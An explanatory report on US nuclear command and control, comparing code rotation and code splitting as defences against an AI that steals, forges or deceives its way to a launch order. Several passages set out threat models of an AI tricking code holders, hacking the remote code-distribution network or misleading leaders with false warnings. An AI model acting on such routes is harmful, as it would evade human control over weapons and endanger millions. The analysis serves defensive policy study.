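# Can changing or shared launch codes keep AI from starting a nuclear war?

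## How a nuclear launch is authorised

Secret codes guard nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. In the United States, the president has a code that proves who is speaking, missile crews have codes for checking that an order is genuine, and some weapons have electronic locks that open only when someone enters the right code. Armed forces are now bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into the systems around these weapons, which raises the question of whether better codes can stop an AI that needs a code to launch.

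The military could change its launch codes very often, so that a stolen code soon stops working (code rotation). It could also split each code among several people, so that an AI that robbed or deceived one of them would still not have enough to launch. Nobody seems to have published a scheme of either kind aimed at AI, though both ideas draw on long military practice and well-understood cryptography. Whether they would help depends on what the existing codes do and when in a launch they do it.

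More is publicly known about the American system than about any other, though much of it remains secret. Official handbooks outline it, but most of the minute-by-minute detail comes from Bruce Blair, who worked in an underground launch centre in Montana in the 1970s, where he held the keys to dozens of missiles, and later wrote several books on nuclear command.

### From warning to launch

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. This power, called sole authority, is official policy under the Department of Defense's 2013 directive on the safety and control of the arsenal, *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program*. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither military leaders nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers need not obey an illegal order, but the Service considers consultation and a changed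 order more likely than outright refusal. Some members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power.

The president exercises launch authority through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consist of the sensors, networks, command posts and procedures that warn leaders of attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. One estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) is that NC3 includes 250 separate systems. Launch on warning, which means firing back before the enemy's missiles land, strains these systems most. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the timetable for an attack by Russian land-based missiles, which take about 30 minutes to reach the United States.

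Within a minute of the Russian launch, infrared satellites detect the rockets' hot plumes. Warning crews at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and at US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, have until about the fourth minute to report how confident they are that nuclear missiles are on their way. Existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*).

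Ground radars pick up the missiles only between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. Their confirmation matters because a fault or a trick of the light that causes a false satellite warning is unlikely to cause a false radar warning as well. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* calls for two independent sources of information that work on "different physical principles", such as infrared and radar, which the military calls dual phenomenology. On Blair's timetable, however, the president hears about the attack before the radars confirm it.

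If the warning crews report medium or high confidence, duty officers hold an emergency conference, bringing the president onto the line between the fourth and ninth minutes with whichever senior advisers they can reach. An officer then takes about a minute to describe the threat and the possible responses. Blair's 2019 account says this officer is the head of Strategic Command, but his *Loose cannons* (2020), published three months later, says it is a one-star officer or a colonel at the Pentagon's command centre, so even the best public account leaves some details uncertain. Blair adds that the advisers only listen unless the president asks for their views.

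The president chooses from a set of prepared war plans, which a military aide carries in a case called the "football", or asks Strategic Command to draw up something else if there is time. The president may have very little time to decide. Blair allows roughly six minutes, and the Congressional Research Service cites estimates of less than 10. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half the time of a land-based one, which would leave even less time.

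The president then tells the Pentagon command centre which option to carry out. To confirm the president's identity, the duty officer reads out a sequence of letters, and the president gives the matching response from a laminated card called the "biscuit". Blair allows half a minute for the instruction and this check together. The check establishes that the caller is the president but doesn't test whether the president has understood the situation.

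Over the next two or three minutes the command centre writes the launch order, called an emergency action message, and sends it directly to the crews of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. The message is about half as long as a tweet and contains the time of launch, the chosen option, codes that unlock the missiles and codes that show the order is genuine. Submarine and missile crews open their safes and compare the codes inside with those in the message. If the codes match, two officers in an underground launch centre each turn a key. On submarines, two senior officers must also fetch the firing key from another safe.

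Sources disagree about how fast crews can carry out a launch order. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives 60 seconds for land-based missiles and 12 minutes for submarines, while *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) gives two to seven minutes for land-based missiles and 15 to 20 for submarines. On Blair's timetable, the American land-based missiles, which nobody can recall after launch, leave their silos between the 22nd and 27th minutes, just before the first Russian warheads arrive.

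A president does not have to act this fast. Submarines at sea could survive an attack and fire later, and if a war began with conventional weapons, a decision to use nuclear weapons first might take days. But planners in the 1960s designed the procedure for the fastest case, so every check on a launch order has had to be quick enough for that case.

### Four things called "the nuclear codes"

Popular accounts use "the nuclear codes" to mean at least four different things, and what an AI could do would depend heavily on which one it obtained.

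The president's identification codes, officially nicknamed the Gold Codes, are on the card known as the biscuit. They only show that the person on the line is the president or a lawful successor. A thief could not use the card to fire a missile, and would still have to convince a duty officer on a conference call that they were the president. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) recounts that Jimmy Carter's card once went to the cleaners and that FBI agents took Ronald Reagan's by accident after the attempt on his life.

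A launch order carries authentication codes, secret values that show it came from someone entitled to give it. The crews keep their copies in safes, in what the military calls the Sealed Authenticator System. Blair writes that, contrary to popular belief, the president does not have these codes and they have always stayed in military hands. Bellovin, a computer scientist who works from published documents, places authorisation codes in the football, but Blair handled the crews' codes himself and is the more reliable source. Blair concludes from his own service that a crew that received a message with the right codes could not tell whether the president had approved it or someone else with access to the codes had sent it.

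Crews use launch codes, also called enable or unlock codes, to release the equipment for launch. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, the crew of a land-based missile cannot launch it without a code from outside, and submarine and bomber crews also need a code that arrives with the order. Blair and colleagues explain that for a limited strike, crews receive a code that unlocks only particular missiles for particular targets. The Air Force changes the codes in its silos every year.

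A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into the weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. Recent PALs take six or 12 digits, and according to Bellovin, the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong attempts. The PAL is probably the strongest of the four locks, but it plays almost no part in the launch sequence above. Blair and colleagues write that on silo and submarine missiles, technicians unlock the PAL before they fit the warhead to the missile. The PAL is therefore already open on a missile that is ready to fire, which leaves the launch code, the crew and the keys to prevent a launch.

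In the most famous story about nuclear codes, Blair reported that Strategic Air Command, which then ran the land-based missiles, kept the code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. In *The secret code is 00000000*, a reply on a cryptographers' mailing list, Bellovin (2004) pointed out that Blair's note had confused a PAL with a use control system, which regulates the launch vehicle. The zeros were the code for the launch system, which would not have protected a warhead detached from its missile, whatever the code.

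### Kennedy's order and what the locks were for

PALs began with American weapons in Europe. By the early 1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons with the forces of NATO, the Western alliance, and had little control over some of them. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter from a computer security textbook, quotes a report of a visit to a German airfield where a foreign pilot sat in a fully armed aircraft and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and one of the visitors, Agnew, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

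On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy committed the government to putting coded locks, known as permissive action links (PALs), on all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) is dated four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although the textbook chapter presents the decision as a response to that crisis. The order did not cover missiles in American silos. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to lock those missiles. Even in Europe the work went slowly, and Bellovin found that half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

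The week before, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a memorandum listing four possible aims for such a lock, in rising order of difficulty. It could stop a single deranged person. It could meet the legal and political requirement for American control. It could stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission during high tension or combat. Finally, it could make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought this last aim was impossible to guarantee unless the weapon destroyed itself when someone tampered with it.

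Bellovin holds that PALs were meant to deal with physical capture and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. He is right about the officers in the silos, whom the order did not cover, but his account is too narrow in general because Wiesner's third aim includes "our own" forces. All four aims concern an adversary with physical access to the weapon. Authentication codes were meant to protect against an adversary that sent a convincing message from a distance.

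### Authorisation, environment and intent

American designers eventually settled on a rule that the textbook chapter gives as "authorization, environment, intent". A warhead may detonate only if three conditions hold. First, the president or a lawful successor must have authorised its use. Second, the weapon must have sensed the environment expected in real use, such as, for a missile warhead, hard acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration and heat. Third, the officer in charge of the aircraft, ship or unit must have unambiguously commanded its use, for instance by turning a key.

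The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* explains how the condition of intent works inside the weapon. Switches called stronglinks keep electrical energy away from the detonators. One opens only on a particular pattern of long and short pulses that indicates human intent, and another only on a pattern that indicates the right flight path. The intent pattern "cannot be stored in the weapon and must be entered by a human", so it may at first seem that no machine could meet this condition.

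But the switch cannot detect who or what produced the pulses it responds to. It is designed so that lightning, fire or a crash won't imitate the signal by chance. The official standard is that a weapon in normal conditions must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance, over its lifetime, of detonating before it receives its enabling and arming signals. In his slides, Bellovin describes the device as a safety system, not a security system, and notes that the pattern is unclassified. He did find hints that some intent signals may have cryptographic protection. Without it, the requirement that a human enter the signal is a procedural rule that holds only as long as people keep humans in that role.

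### Always and never

The Department of Defense says the purpose of all these arrangements is to ensure that a nuclear weapon always detonates on its target when the president authorises it, and never at any other time or for any other reason. Insiders call this the always/never rule. The two requirements conflict, because each extra lock makes an unauthorised launch harder but also adds something else that can fail when a genuine order arrives, perhaps after an attack has killed some of the people and cut some of the links the lock depends on.

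To measure the "always" half, Strategic Command estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to fire, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026). The "never" half is not an absolute guarantee. The Department of Defense directive defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, and adds that this "does not imply absolute assurance".

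When the need for weapons to always work on a genuine order has conflicted with the need for them never to work without one, the first has often taken priority. Bellovin was not surprised by the code of eight zeros, because the Pentagon was very worried that a faulty lock or procedure would block a genuine launch. Wiesner reassured Kennedy that in an emergency headquarters could release the combination to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would then be as it was before it had a lock. Britain went further with its submarines. Its government feared an attack might kill everyone able to send a code, so the officers on board keep the arming material in their own safes, with a letter from the prime minister on when to use it.

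The same objection would apply to changing the codes more often or sharing them among more people. A crew that missed the latest change could not act on a genuine order, and a code split into five pieces could not be used if too many of its holders were dead or out of reach.

### Humans in the loop and on the loop

Debates about AI and nuclear weapons use two terms that are easy to confuse. A human is "in the loop" when a system cannot act until a person authorises the action, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself but a person can intervene to stop it. Suppose that software drafted launch orders. An officer would be in the loop if an order went out only when the officer released it, and on the loop if it went out after 60 seconds unless the officer pressed a key. If the officer did nothing, because they were doubtful, distracted or dead, the order would go out only in the second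 case.

People take part in the American launch sequence at several points, and US policy is to keep it that way. It is less clear how much judgement they exercise. Blair and his crewmate practised launch on warning so often that they could fire scores of missiles by reflex within a minute or two of an order, and he wrote that the procedure turns humans into "virtual automatons". The crew's task is to check the codes, so a crew that does it perfectly will launch on any order with the right codes.

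### Three dangers

An AI could play a part in starting a nuclear war in three different ways, and codes have a different bearing on each.

One danger is an unauthorised order, meaning one that did not come from anyone entitled to give it. An AI might steal or forge the codes, or trick someone who holds them, and so produce a message that passes every check. Blair thought it remotely possible that a cyberattack could launch Minuteman missiles, because they fire on receiving a short stream of computer code, whoever sends it. This is the danger that code rotation and code splitting address.

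Another is a mistaken order, in which the president gives a valid order with the correct codes because of false information. An AI could cause this without access to any code, by misreading sensor data or by giving a commander a wrong summary of what an enemy is doing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, describes the decision to launch as the end of a long process with many interdependent systems, and warns that AI in intelligence or conventional weapons could shape it without the leaders' knowledge. He saw no evidence at the time that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) described the integration of AI into nuclear systems as under way. Mistaken warnings long predate AI. Blair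 reports that in the two most frightening American false alarms, the warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alert, when the procedure allowed them three. Stronger codes would have made no difference in those eight minutes, and they would not stop a mistaken order, because the president would still give it with the correct codes.

The remaining danger is that a government might give an AI the authority to order a launch, most plausibly out of fear that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The United States has done something similar with people. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in advance to senior commanders, who passed it further down, and the military distributed the necessary codes accordingly. President Clinton withdrew the authority in about 1993, but according to Blair, nobody took the codes back. A government that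 gave the same authority to software would also have to give it working codes and send it new ones each time they changed.

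## The case for codes that change often

A stolen launch code works until its owner changes it, and the owner may never learn that anyone has copied it. Changing codes regularly limits how long a thief can use one, even if nobody notices the theft. The US Air Force gives much the same reason for changing the codes of its land-based missiles every year. A maintenance sergeant at Minot Air Force Base, quoted in Audit's *Deter and defend* (2017), compared the change to updating a computer password.

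The strongest version of the idea is a one-time code, which the sender uses for a single message and then discards. Cryptographers can prove that even an attacker with unlimited computing power could forge such a message only by luck. Few defences against AI have a guarantee that holds regardless of how capable the AI is.

### Codes that no computer can work out

Nuclear command drove the development of the theory of one-time authentication codes, according to Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*. The sender and receiver share a secret key in advance. The sender uses it to encode the order, or to calculate a short tag sent with it, and the receiver uses the same key to check what arrives.

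Anderson gives a small example. A commander and a subordinate agree to send every order as a number from 000 to 999. The only possible orders are "Attack Russia" and "Attack China". The key has two parts. The first sets which order is even and which is odd. The second is a secret remainder that every genuine order must leave when divided by 337. Suppose Russia is even and the remainder is 12. Only 012, 349 and 686 leave that remainder, so 012 and 686 mean "Attack Russia" and 349 means "Attack China".

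Suppose an enemy takes over the channel, knowing the method but not the key. Any number the enemy sends will leave a remainder between 0 and 336, and the chance that it is the secret one is 1 in 337. A faster computer doesn't improve those odds, because the enemy has no information that makes one remainder more likely than another. The enemy also doesn't know whether "even" means Russia or China, so the chance of forging the particular order it wants is 1 in 674.

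The scheme fails once the enemy sees a genuine order. If the enemy intercepts 012 on its way to the subordinate, it can add 337 and send on 349 instead. The remainder is still 12, so the subordinate accepts the order, but the number is now odd, so the missiles go to the other country. The enemy can do this every time without knowing the remainder. Cryptographers call this substitution, as opposed to impersonation, which is making up a valid message from scratch.

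Longer tags make impersonation harder. With a tag of 128 binary digits, the length Anderson gives for a widely used modern standard, a forger who guesses at random succeeds about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ tries. But a bigger divisor would not fix the weakness in Anderson's example, because the enemy could add the bigger number just as easily. To prevent substitution, the tag must depend on the order in a way the enemy cannot predict.

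One standard method gives each order a number, *m*, and uses two secret numbers, *a* and *b*. The tag is the remainder when *a* × *m* + *b* is divided by 337. If *a* is 50 and *b* is 100, "Attack Russia" (order 1) has the tag 150 and "Attack China" (order 2) has the tag 200. An enemy who intercepts order 1 with its tag can narrow *a* and *b* down to 337 possible pairs, but each pair gives a different tag for order 2. The enemy's chance of successfully altering the order is therefore back to 1 in 337, and a larger divisor now makes it as small as the designer likes.

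This protection lasts for one message. If the commander sends both orders with the same key, the enemy can subtract one tag from the other to find *a*, work out *b*, and then forge any order. Using a new key for every message prevents this and also stops the enemy from recording a genuine order and resending it later.

The drawback is that both ends must hold matching keys before they need them. American submarines carry something similar on cards. *Biscuits, Cookies, and Nuclear Bombs* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), by the nuclear policy scholar Jeffrey Lewis, quotes the journalist Douglas Waller's description of them. A machine at the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes the US government's codes, stamps the same random characters on two plastic cards and seals each in foil before anyone can see them. One card goes aboard the submarine, and Strategic Command keeps the other so it can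 copy the characters into a launch order.

No amount of computing power would help an AI guess the characters on a sealed card. But as Waller describes them, the characters don't depend on the order's contents, so they work more like a password than an authentication tag. Something else in the system has to stop someone who intercepts an order from keeping the code and changing the rest of the order.

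### What a change of code buys

Codes that stay in place for months, like those in the missile silos, lack the guarantee of a one-time code. Changing them more often helps a lot against some attackers but hardly at all against others.

Changing a code often does almost nothing against blind guessing. A six-digit code has a million possible values. If the code never changes, an attacker who makes ten guesses a day can try 3,650 values in a year, which gives a 0.365% chance of finding it. If the code changes daily, the attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day, or 0.364% over the year. The only real difference is that the attacker would be certain to find the unchanging code after 274 years. Daily changes also wouldn't stop a fast guesser, since an attacker making a thousand guesses a second could try all million values in 17 minutes.

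Longer codes and a limit on wrong attempts work much better. Adding two digits cuts the chance of a correct guess to a hundredth of what it was, and a lock that disables the weapon after a few wrong attempts makes fast guessing useless. But people have to enter some codes themselves, and Anderson notes that the US weapons laboratories found passwords of more than 12 digits unusable under battlefield conditions.

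Rotation is much more useful against a single theft. A code copied at a random moment stays valid for an average of six months if codes change yearly and 12 hours if they change daily. With daily changes, the thief must use the code quickly or steal again, and each new theft is another chance of getting caught. Frequent changes also help against slow codebreaking. If an attacker needs a month to work out a key from intercepted messages, a key that lasts a day will expire long before then.

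These averages apply only if the thief steals the code before planning the attack. Daily changes would not stop an attacker who got everything else ready first and stole the code at the last moment, because the code would need to work only for the few minutes it takes to send an order.

Changing the codes often would also do little against an intruder who stays in the system that distributes them. The intruder steals each new code as it is issued, whether the codes change every year or every hour.

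### The spy who sold the keys

The US Navy had an intruder of this kind for about 18 years. In October 1967 John Walker, a warrant officer at a submarine headquarters in Virginia, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to spy for money. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), the papers he brought included the following month's settings for an American encryption machine. How long a stolen code is useful depends on how often the codes change and how far ahead the thief can get them. If a month of daily codes is printed in advance, a thief can steal the whole month at once.

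In January 1968 North Korea captured the USS *Pueblo*, a spy ship carrying another encryption machine, the KW-7. According to an extract from Jack Cheevers's *Act of War* on the naval history site Station HYPO, so many units relied on the KW-7 that the NSA kept a modified version in service, assuming that daily code changes would keep it secure. That would have been sensible if the Soviets had obtained only the machine, but Walker had left them a set of KW-7 codes earlier that month, and he later sold them the manual describing the modifications.

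Replacing the machines would not have solved the problem either. Walker and Jerry Whitworth, a friend he had recruited, would have passed any new system straight to the Soviets, as Smith (1997) notes in *Ultra and the Walker Case*. Smith, a US Navy captain, writes that the Navy never seriously questioned its codes because the NSA thought them secure against codebreaking, which they probably were. A Soviet defector said that Walker's material let the KGB decipher more than a million messages.

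Changing the codes regularly did nothing to expose the ring. The FBI caught Walker in 1985 because his former wife reported him. Heath (2005), a US Army major who wrote a master's thesis on the case, found that far too many people had access to the keys and that the Navy's audits could not, even in theory, have detected copying. An audit can confirm that a key list is still in its safe, but not whether someone has photographed it.

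The Walker case is only limited evidence against rotation, because Walker sold keys for reading messages. An enemy can still use an expired encryption key to read messages it recorded while the key was in force, but no crew will accept an expired authentication code. Smith thinks many of the messages were probably months old by the time the Soviets read them. Walker made only about two deliveries a year and claimed to have supplied mostly old keys, though USNI News doubts that many commentators believe him. A spy who delivered so rarely could hardly have helped anyone forge a launch order if the authentication codes had changed every day. An AI inside the network that distributes the codes would not face that delay.

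Cheevers also writes that when the FBI arrested Walker, he was trying to hand over authentication codes that could have launched American nuclear missiles. This is hard to reconcile with the USNI News account, which describes the delivery as 127 classified documents from the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*. Walker's son worked in the ship's administration office, an unlikely place to find the codes that missile crews keep in their safes.

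### Changing the codes in 450 silos

The annual code change for America's Minuteman III missiles is called Olympic Step. Until recently it was a large operation, because each silo has its own code and a team had to install it on site. Post's *90 MXG completes ICU II* describes how the 90th Missile Wing in Wyoming changed the codes in its 150 silos, covering ten silos a day and spending a week on each of its three squadrons. Ten teams opened the sites, four changed the codes, ten provided security and two carried the coded equipment to and from the base. In total, the teams had 72 to 86 people, some of whom worked 12 to 14 hours a day.

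Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance* (2012) reported that silos are most vulnerable during maintenance such as code changes, when crews are working on the missiles. The wing kept an assault team and a helicopter on alert around the clock in case attackers seized a silo.

In 2024, Air Force crews remotely changed the codes across the entire land-based missile force for the first time, sending the new codes to the silos from their underground launch centres. The upgrade that made this possible began in 2004 and required teams to visit every silo to install new equipment. According to Post, two officers can now do in one shift what used to take a wing three weeks.

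According to Air Force figures in *20AF completes first NAF-wide Remote Code Change* (Noffsinger, 2024), changing the codes remotely instead of visiting 450 silos saved about 70,000 hours of work over four months and kept silos from standing open for 1,800 hours. It also cut the time codes spent in transit by 360 hours a year. The Air Force doesn't seem to have published a comparable account of the 2025 or 2026 changes.

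The 1,800 hours work out at four hours per silo. Changing the codes by hand every day would therefore have meant 657,000 open-site hours a year across the 450 silos. That is equivalent to keeping 75 silos, or one in six, open at all times, exposed to the intruders the policy was meant to keep out. The work would also have taken more than 25 million hours of labour a year, enough to occupy nearly 13,000 people full time.

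Changing the codes often is therefore practical only if they are sent electronically. The remote system might allow more frequent changes, but the Air Force has presented it as a way to save labour and reduce physical access, and still describes the code change as annual.

### Open silos or an open network

An Air Force captain quoted by Noffsinger says the new method significantly reduces the vulnerabilities that come with physical access. This is surely right, because fewer people enter the silos, fewer hatches stand open, and, as Airforce Technology reports, there is less need to move code components between the base and the missile field.

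In exchange, the silos now contain equipment that accepts new codes remotely. Anyone who could break into that connection might copy the codes in transit, replace them, or corrupt them so that the missiles could not fire. An attacker once had to reach a silo to tamper with its codes, but a flaw in the remote system could affect many silos at once.

The older method was also partly electronic. *Updating The Code For Doomsday* (Booher, 2004) reported that officers at Minot received the new codes from Strategic Command over a fibre-optic link, then copied them onto storage media for crews to take into the field. At the time, crews still installed everything by hand. The upgrade extended the electronic part of the route, which had ended at the base, to the silo.

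The Air Force hasn't said publicly how it protects the codes along that route. Encryption is the obvious answer, but it has to start from a key that both ends already share. If the system used each year's key to encrypt the next year's, an intruder who stole one key could read every later one, so changing the codes wouldn't shut the intruder out.

One way to break the chain is to deliver part of each new key by hand, on a device that never touches the network. Each wing has 15 launch centres and 150 silos, so couriers who visited only the launch centres would have a tenth as many sites to reach as those who visited the silos. The silos would still need an independent secret to tell a genuine update from a false one. Army Recognition's *U.S. Plans $2 Billion Underground Network for New LGM-35A Sentinel ICBM* (2026) reports plans for new hardened underground links, so the route will change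 again when the Sentinel missile replaces the Minuteman III.

The remote system probably makes the missiles safer from human attackers, but the balance is less favourable against an AI. Distributing codes electronically reduces the risk from open silos, which an AI could not enter without human help. But it may increase the risk of an attack through the network, where an AI's skill at hacking might help it.

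### When a force misses a change

A missile and its launch centre can work together only if their codes match. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Code change bolsters ICBM security* explains that both places hold the codes, which let them communicate securely. An officer quoted by Booher said that the codes also allow the missiles to launch. If the launch centre switches to new codes while a silo still has the old ones, the silo will reject a genuine command as it would a forged one, because the codes don't match.

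The Air Force can manage this risk closely during a yearly change. It chooses a quiet period and works through the silos a few at a time, and while one launch centre changes its codes, another watches over its missiles. Daily changes would create far more opportunities for error. Suppose, for illustration, that an update fails at one silo in 10,000. Yearly changes to 450 silos would then produce one failure about every 22 years, while daily changes would produce about 16 a year. Operators would probably find and fix most of these within hours. But under a daily schedule, a change would always be due within 24 hours of an attack, when the communication links were most likely to fail.

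Submarines have a harder problem because they are hard to contact for long periods. A submarine on a 70-day patrol could change its codes daily only if it received each new code by radio or sailed with all 70 on board. The crew might miss a code sent by radio, and a spy like Walker would want to copy a stock of 70 future codes.

Crews can allow for late or missed deliveries by accepting the old code for a while after the new one is due. But they will then also accept the old code from a thief, so each extra day they allow keeps a stolen code usable for another day.

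Weapons can also receive the wrong code. *pals* (1998), a message to a cryptography mailing list, asserts that this occasionally happened when technicians changed the codes in PALs, and that the weapon then had to go back to the Pantex plant in Texas for disassembly. The message gives no figures and nobody appears to have confirmed it, but a system with frequent code changes could plausibly fail this way.

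### Eight zeros

In 2004, Blair published the story that the Minuteman launch code had been eight zeros, and Bellovin pointed out that the code had nothing to do with PALs. The military disputed the story in 2014, when the House Armed Services Committee asked about it. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military replied that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

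Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual instructed crews to keep the eight code wheels on their launch panel at 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. A crew member turned a switch, and the panel supplied a "secure code" (the manual's term) to unlock the missiles.

Judging by the manual, both sides could be literally right. The zeros may have been only the position of the wheels, while the code that unlocked the missiles was a different one stored inside the panel. If so, the military's denial was accurate but irrelevant, because the crew already had everything it needed to unlock the missiles. Blair's main claim, that the code did nothing to restrain the crews, is true in either case.

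Blair also explains that this changed in 1977 because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. It decided to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. To prevent the other from launching alone, it removed the unlocking code from the launch centre, and from then on the code arrived only with a launch order. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, credits the change to Blair's complaints to Congress. Blair's version is more convincing because he quotes the command's declassified history, which gives the sleeping crew member as the reason.

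Changing the code more often would not have fixed the old arrangement. Even if the panel had held a new code every morning, the crew could still have used it by turning the same switch. The code became an obstacle only when the military moved it out of the crew's reach.

### The president's missing card

Presidents have lost track of their codes too. The best-known case comes from General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, under President Clinton. Shelton writes in *Did President Clinton or One of His Aides Lose the Nuclear Codes?* that an official visited the White House every 30 days to check the president's identification codes and replaced them every four months. Around 2000, an aide told the official that Clinton had the codes but was in an important meeting. The official agreed to check the following month, when a colleague heard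 the same excuse. The codes had been missing for months when they were next due for replacement and the aide had to admit that nobody knew where they were.

The details are uncertain. Robert Patterson, a former military aide to Clinton, dated a similar loss to 1998, and CBS News notes that it is unclear whether the two men were describing the same incident. Stories about other presidents also vary. *All the King's Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the FBI recovered Reagan's codes from a hospital rubbish bin.

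Shelton claims that a launch would have been impossible without the president's codes. Lewis disputes this in Arms Control Wonk, because Strategic Command has its own codes for authenticating orders to the crews. He thinks a group of senior officials could have ordered a strike without the president's card, although they would have been exceeding their authority. The loss would have made it very difficult to convince the next people in the chain that the order was lawful.

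If Shelton's account is right, the scheduled replacement of the codes exposed the loss after the monthly checks had missed it. If the codes had changed every month, the aide's excuse could not have worked for so long. Shelton also says that the military issued new codes within minutes of learning that the old ones were missing. Once somebody notices a loss, replacing the codes immediately is better than waiting for any scheduled change. The Pentagon then changed its procedure so that an official who came to check the codes had to wait until he had seen them, even if the president was in a meeting.

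## The case for splitting codes among several people

Splitting a code works better than changing it against an intruder who stays in the system that distributes the codes. If an order needs parts from three people in three places, an intruder who has spent years in one place still has only one part and must start again in another.

Each additional person an attacker must approach also adds a risk of discovery. If each person has an even chance of noticing and raising the alarm, an attacker who needs one part of the code succeeds half the time, but one who needs three parts succeeds only one time in eight. The calculation is the same whether the attacker is a spy or an AI.

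Nuclear forces have used multi-party control for decades, mostly relying on people and physical locks. Under multi-party control, no one person can complete an action alone. The best-known form is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to be present and act together.

### Two officers and two launch centres

In the older Minuteman launch centres, the switches for the two launch keys were 12 feet apart so that nobody could turn both at once, according to the National Park Service. Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button*, an article from an Air Force public affairs office, that the newer equipment has a key and three other switches, and the two officers must turn all four together. This casts only one "launch vote". A launch takes two votes, either from two separate crews or from one crew and an airborne command post.

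A single U.S. launch crew may be able to launch missiles if no other crew stops it, although a major quoted by Wiese says that "one crew can't launch by themselves". The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) set a timer of at least 30 minutes on a single vote, so that other launch centres have time to notice and block it. This probably means that a lone vote takes effect when the timer runs out, unless somebody cancels it. The rules also require technicians to lock a missile in a safe position if one launch centre can send it a launch command and no other centre can monitor and block it. There would be little need for this if one centre could never launch alone.

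The second crew seems to be in the loop for an immediate launch, which doesn't happen until it votes, but only on the loop for a delayed launch, which goes ahead if it does nothing. Presumably the designers wanted the last surviving launch centre to be able to carry out a genuine order after an attack had destroyed the rest. But this means that protection against a rogue crew depends on the other crews being alive, alert and in contact.

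Under the peacetime rules, when only one launch centre can control a group of missiles, its launch panel normally holds only the code that blocks a launch, so the crew cannot fire the missiles. At high readiness, commanders may give a lone centre the full codes, but then two crews must be on duty there and both must authenticate the order. This removes the separation between two bunkers but still requires four people.

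The Air Force splits knowledge of the codes too. Its rules forbid any individual, courier team or installation team to have any combination of codes and devices that would reveal what is needed to enable or launch a weapon. The official designations of some code documents include the words "Two-Man Control Split Knowledge". Splitting launch codes as a defence against AI would therefore extend an existing Air Force practice.

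Multi-party control also applies to stopping a launch. Wiese reports that several launch centres can together override one that tries to block an authorised order. If a single crew could veto a launch, one intruder or frightened officer could disable the force.

### Nobody alone with a weapon

*Nuclear Command and Control* compares the handling of nuclear weapons to banking, where a large payment may need two officials. At every level below the president, two people must act together. Nobody may be alone in the areas around weapons and their most sensitive components, which are called "no-lone zones". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) describes how to close a vault of such components with two padlocks that no one person can open, or with a lock that needs two combinations. Under a 2013 version of the rules, the Air Force treated it as a violation if a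 lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not they touched it.

The second person is there to watch as well as to help. Both must know the task well enough to spot a mistake or an unauthorised step by the other, and two people who have only interim certification are not allowed to form a team. Splitting a code does not by itself ensure that they watch each other, because the lock can still open if each enters their half without checking what the other is doing.

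British submarines depend even more on agreement between people. The officers hold the arming material on board and can fire the missiles if they agree that the conditions in the prime minister's letter apply. Nobody needs to send them a code, so an AI could not intercept one. But the officers who must agree are all on the same submarine and rely on the same radio to learn whether Britain still exists.

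### Splitting a secret with arithmetic

Giving two people random numbers that add up to the code is safer than giving each person half the digits. A 12-digit code has a trillion possible values, but a thief who steals six of the digits has only a million left to try. A thief who steals one of the random numbers learns nothing about the code, though the code can't be recovered if either number is lost.

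Physical locks can be arranged so that any six people from a group of 11 can open them together, but the arrangement is inconvenient. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which 11 scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, because every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. Each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

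Shamir replaced the locks with a threshold scheme, which splits a secret so that a set number of holders can rebuild it but any smaller group learns nothing about it. His scheme relies on the fact that it takes two points to fix a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. G. R. Blakley published a different scheme the same year.

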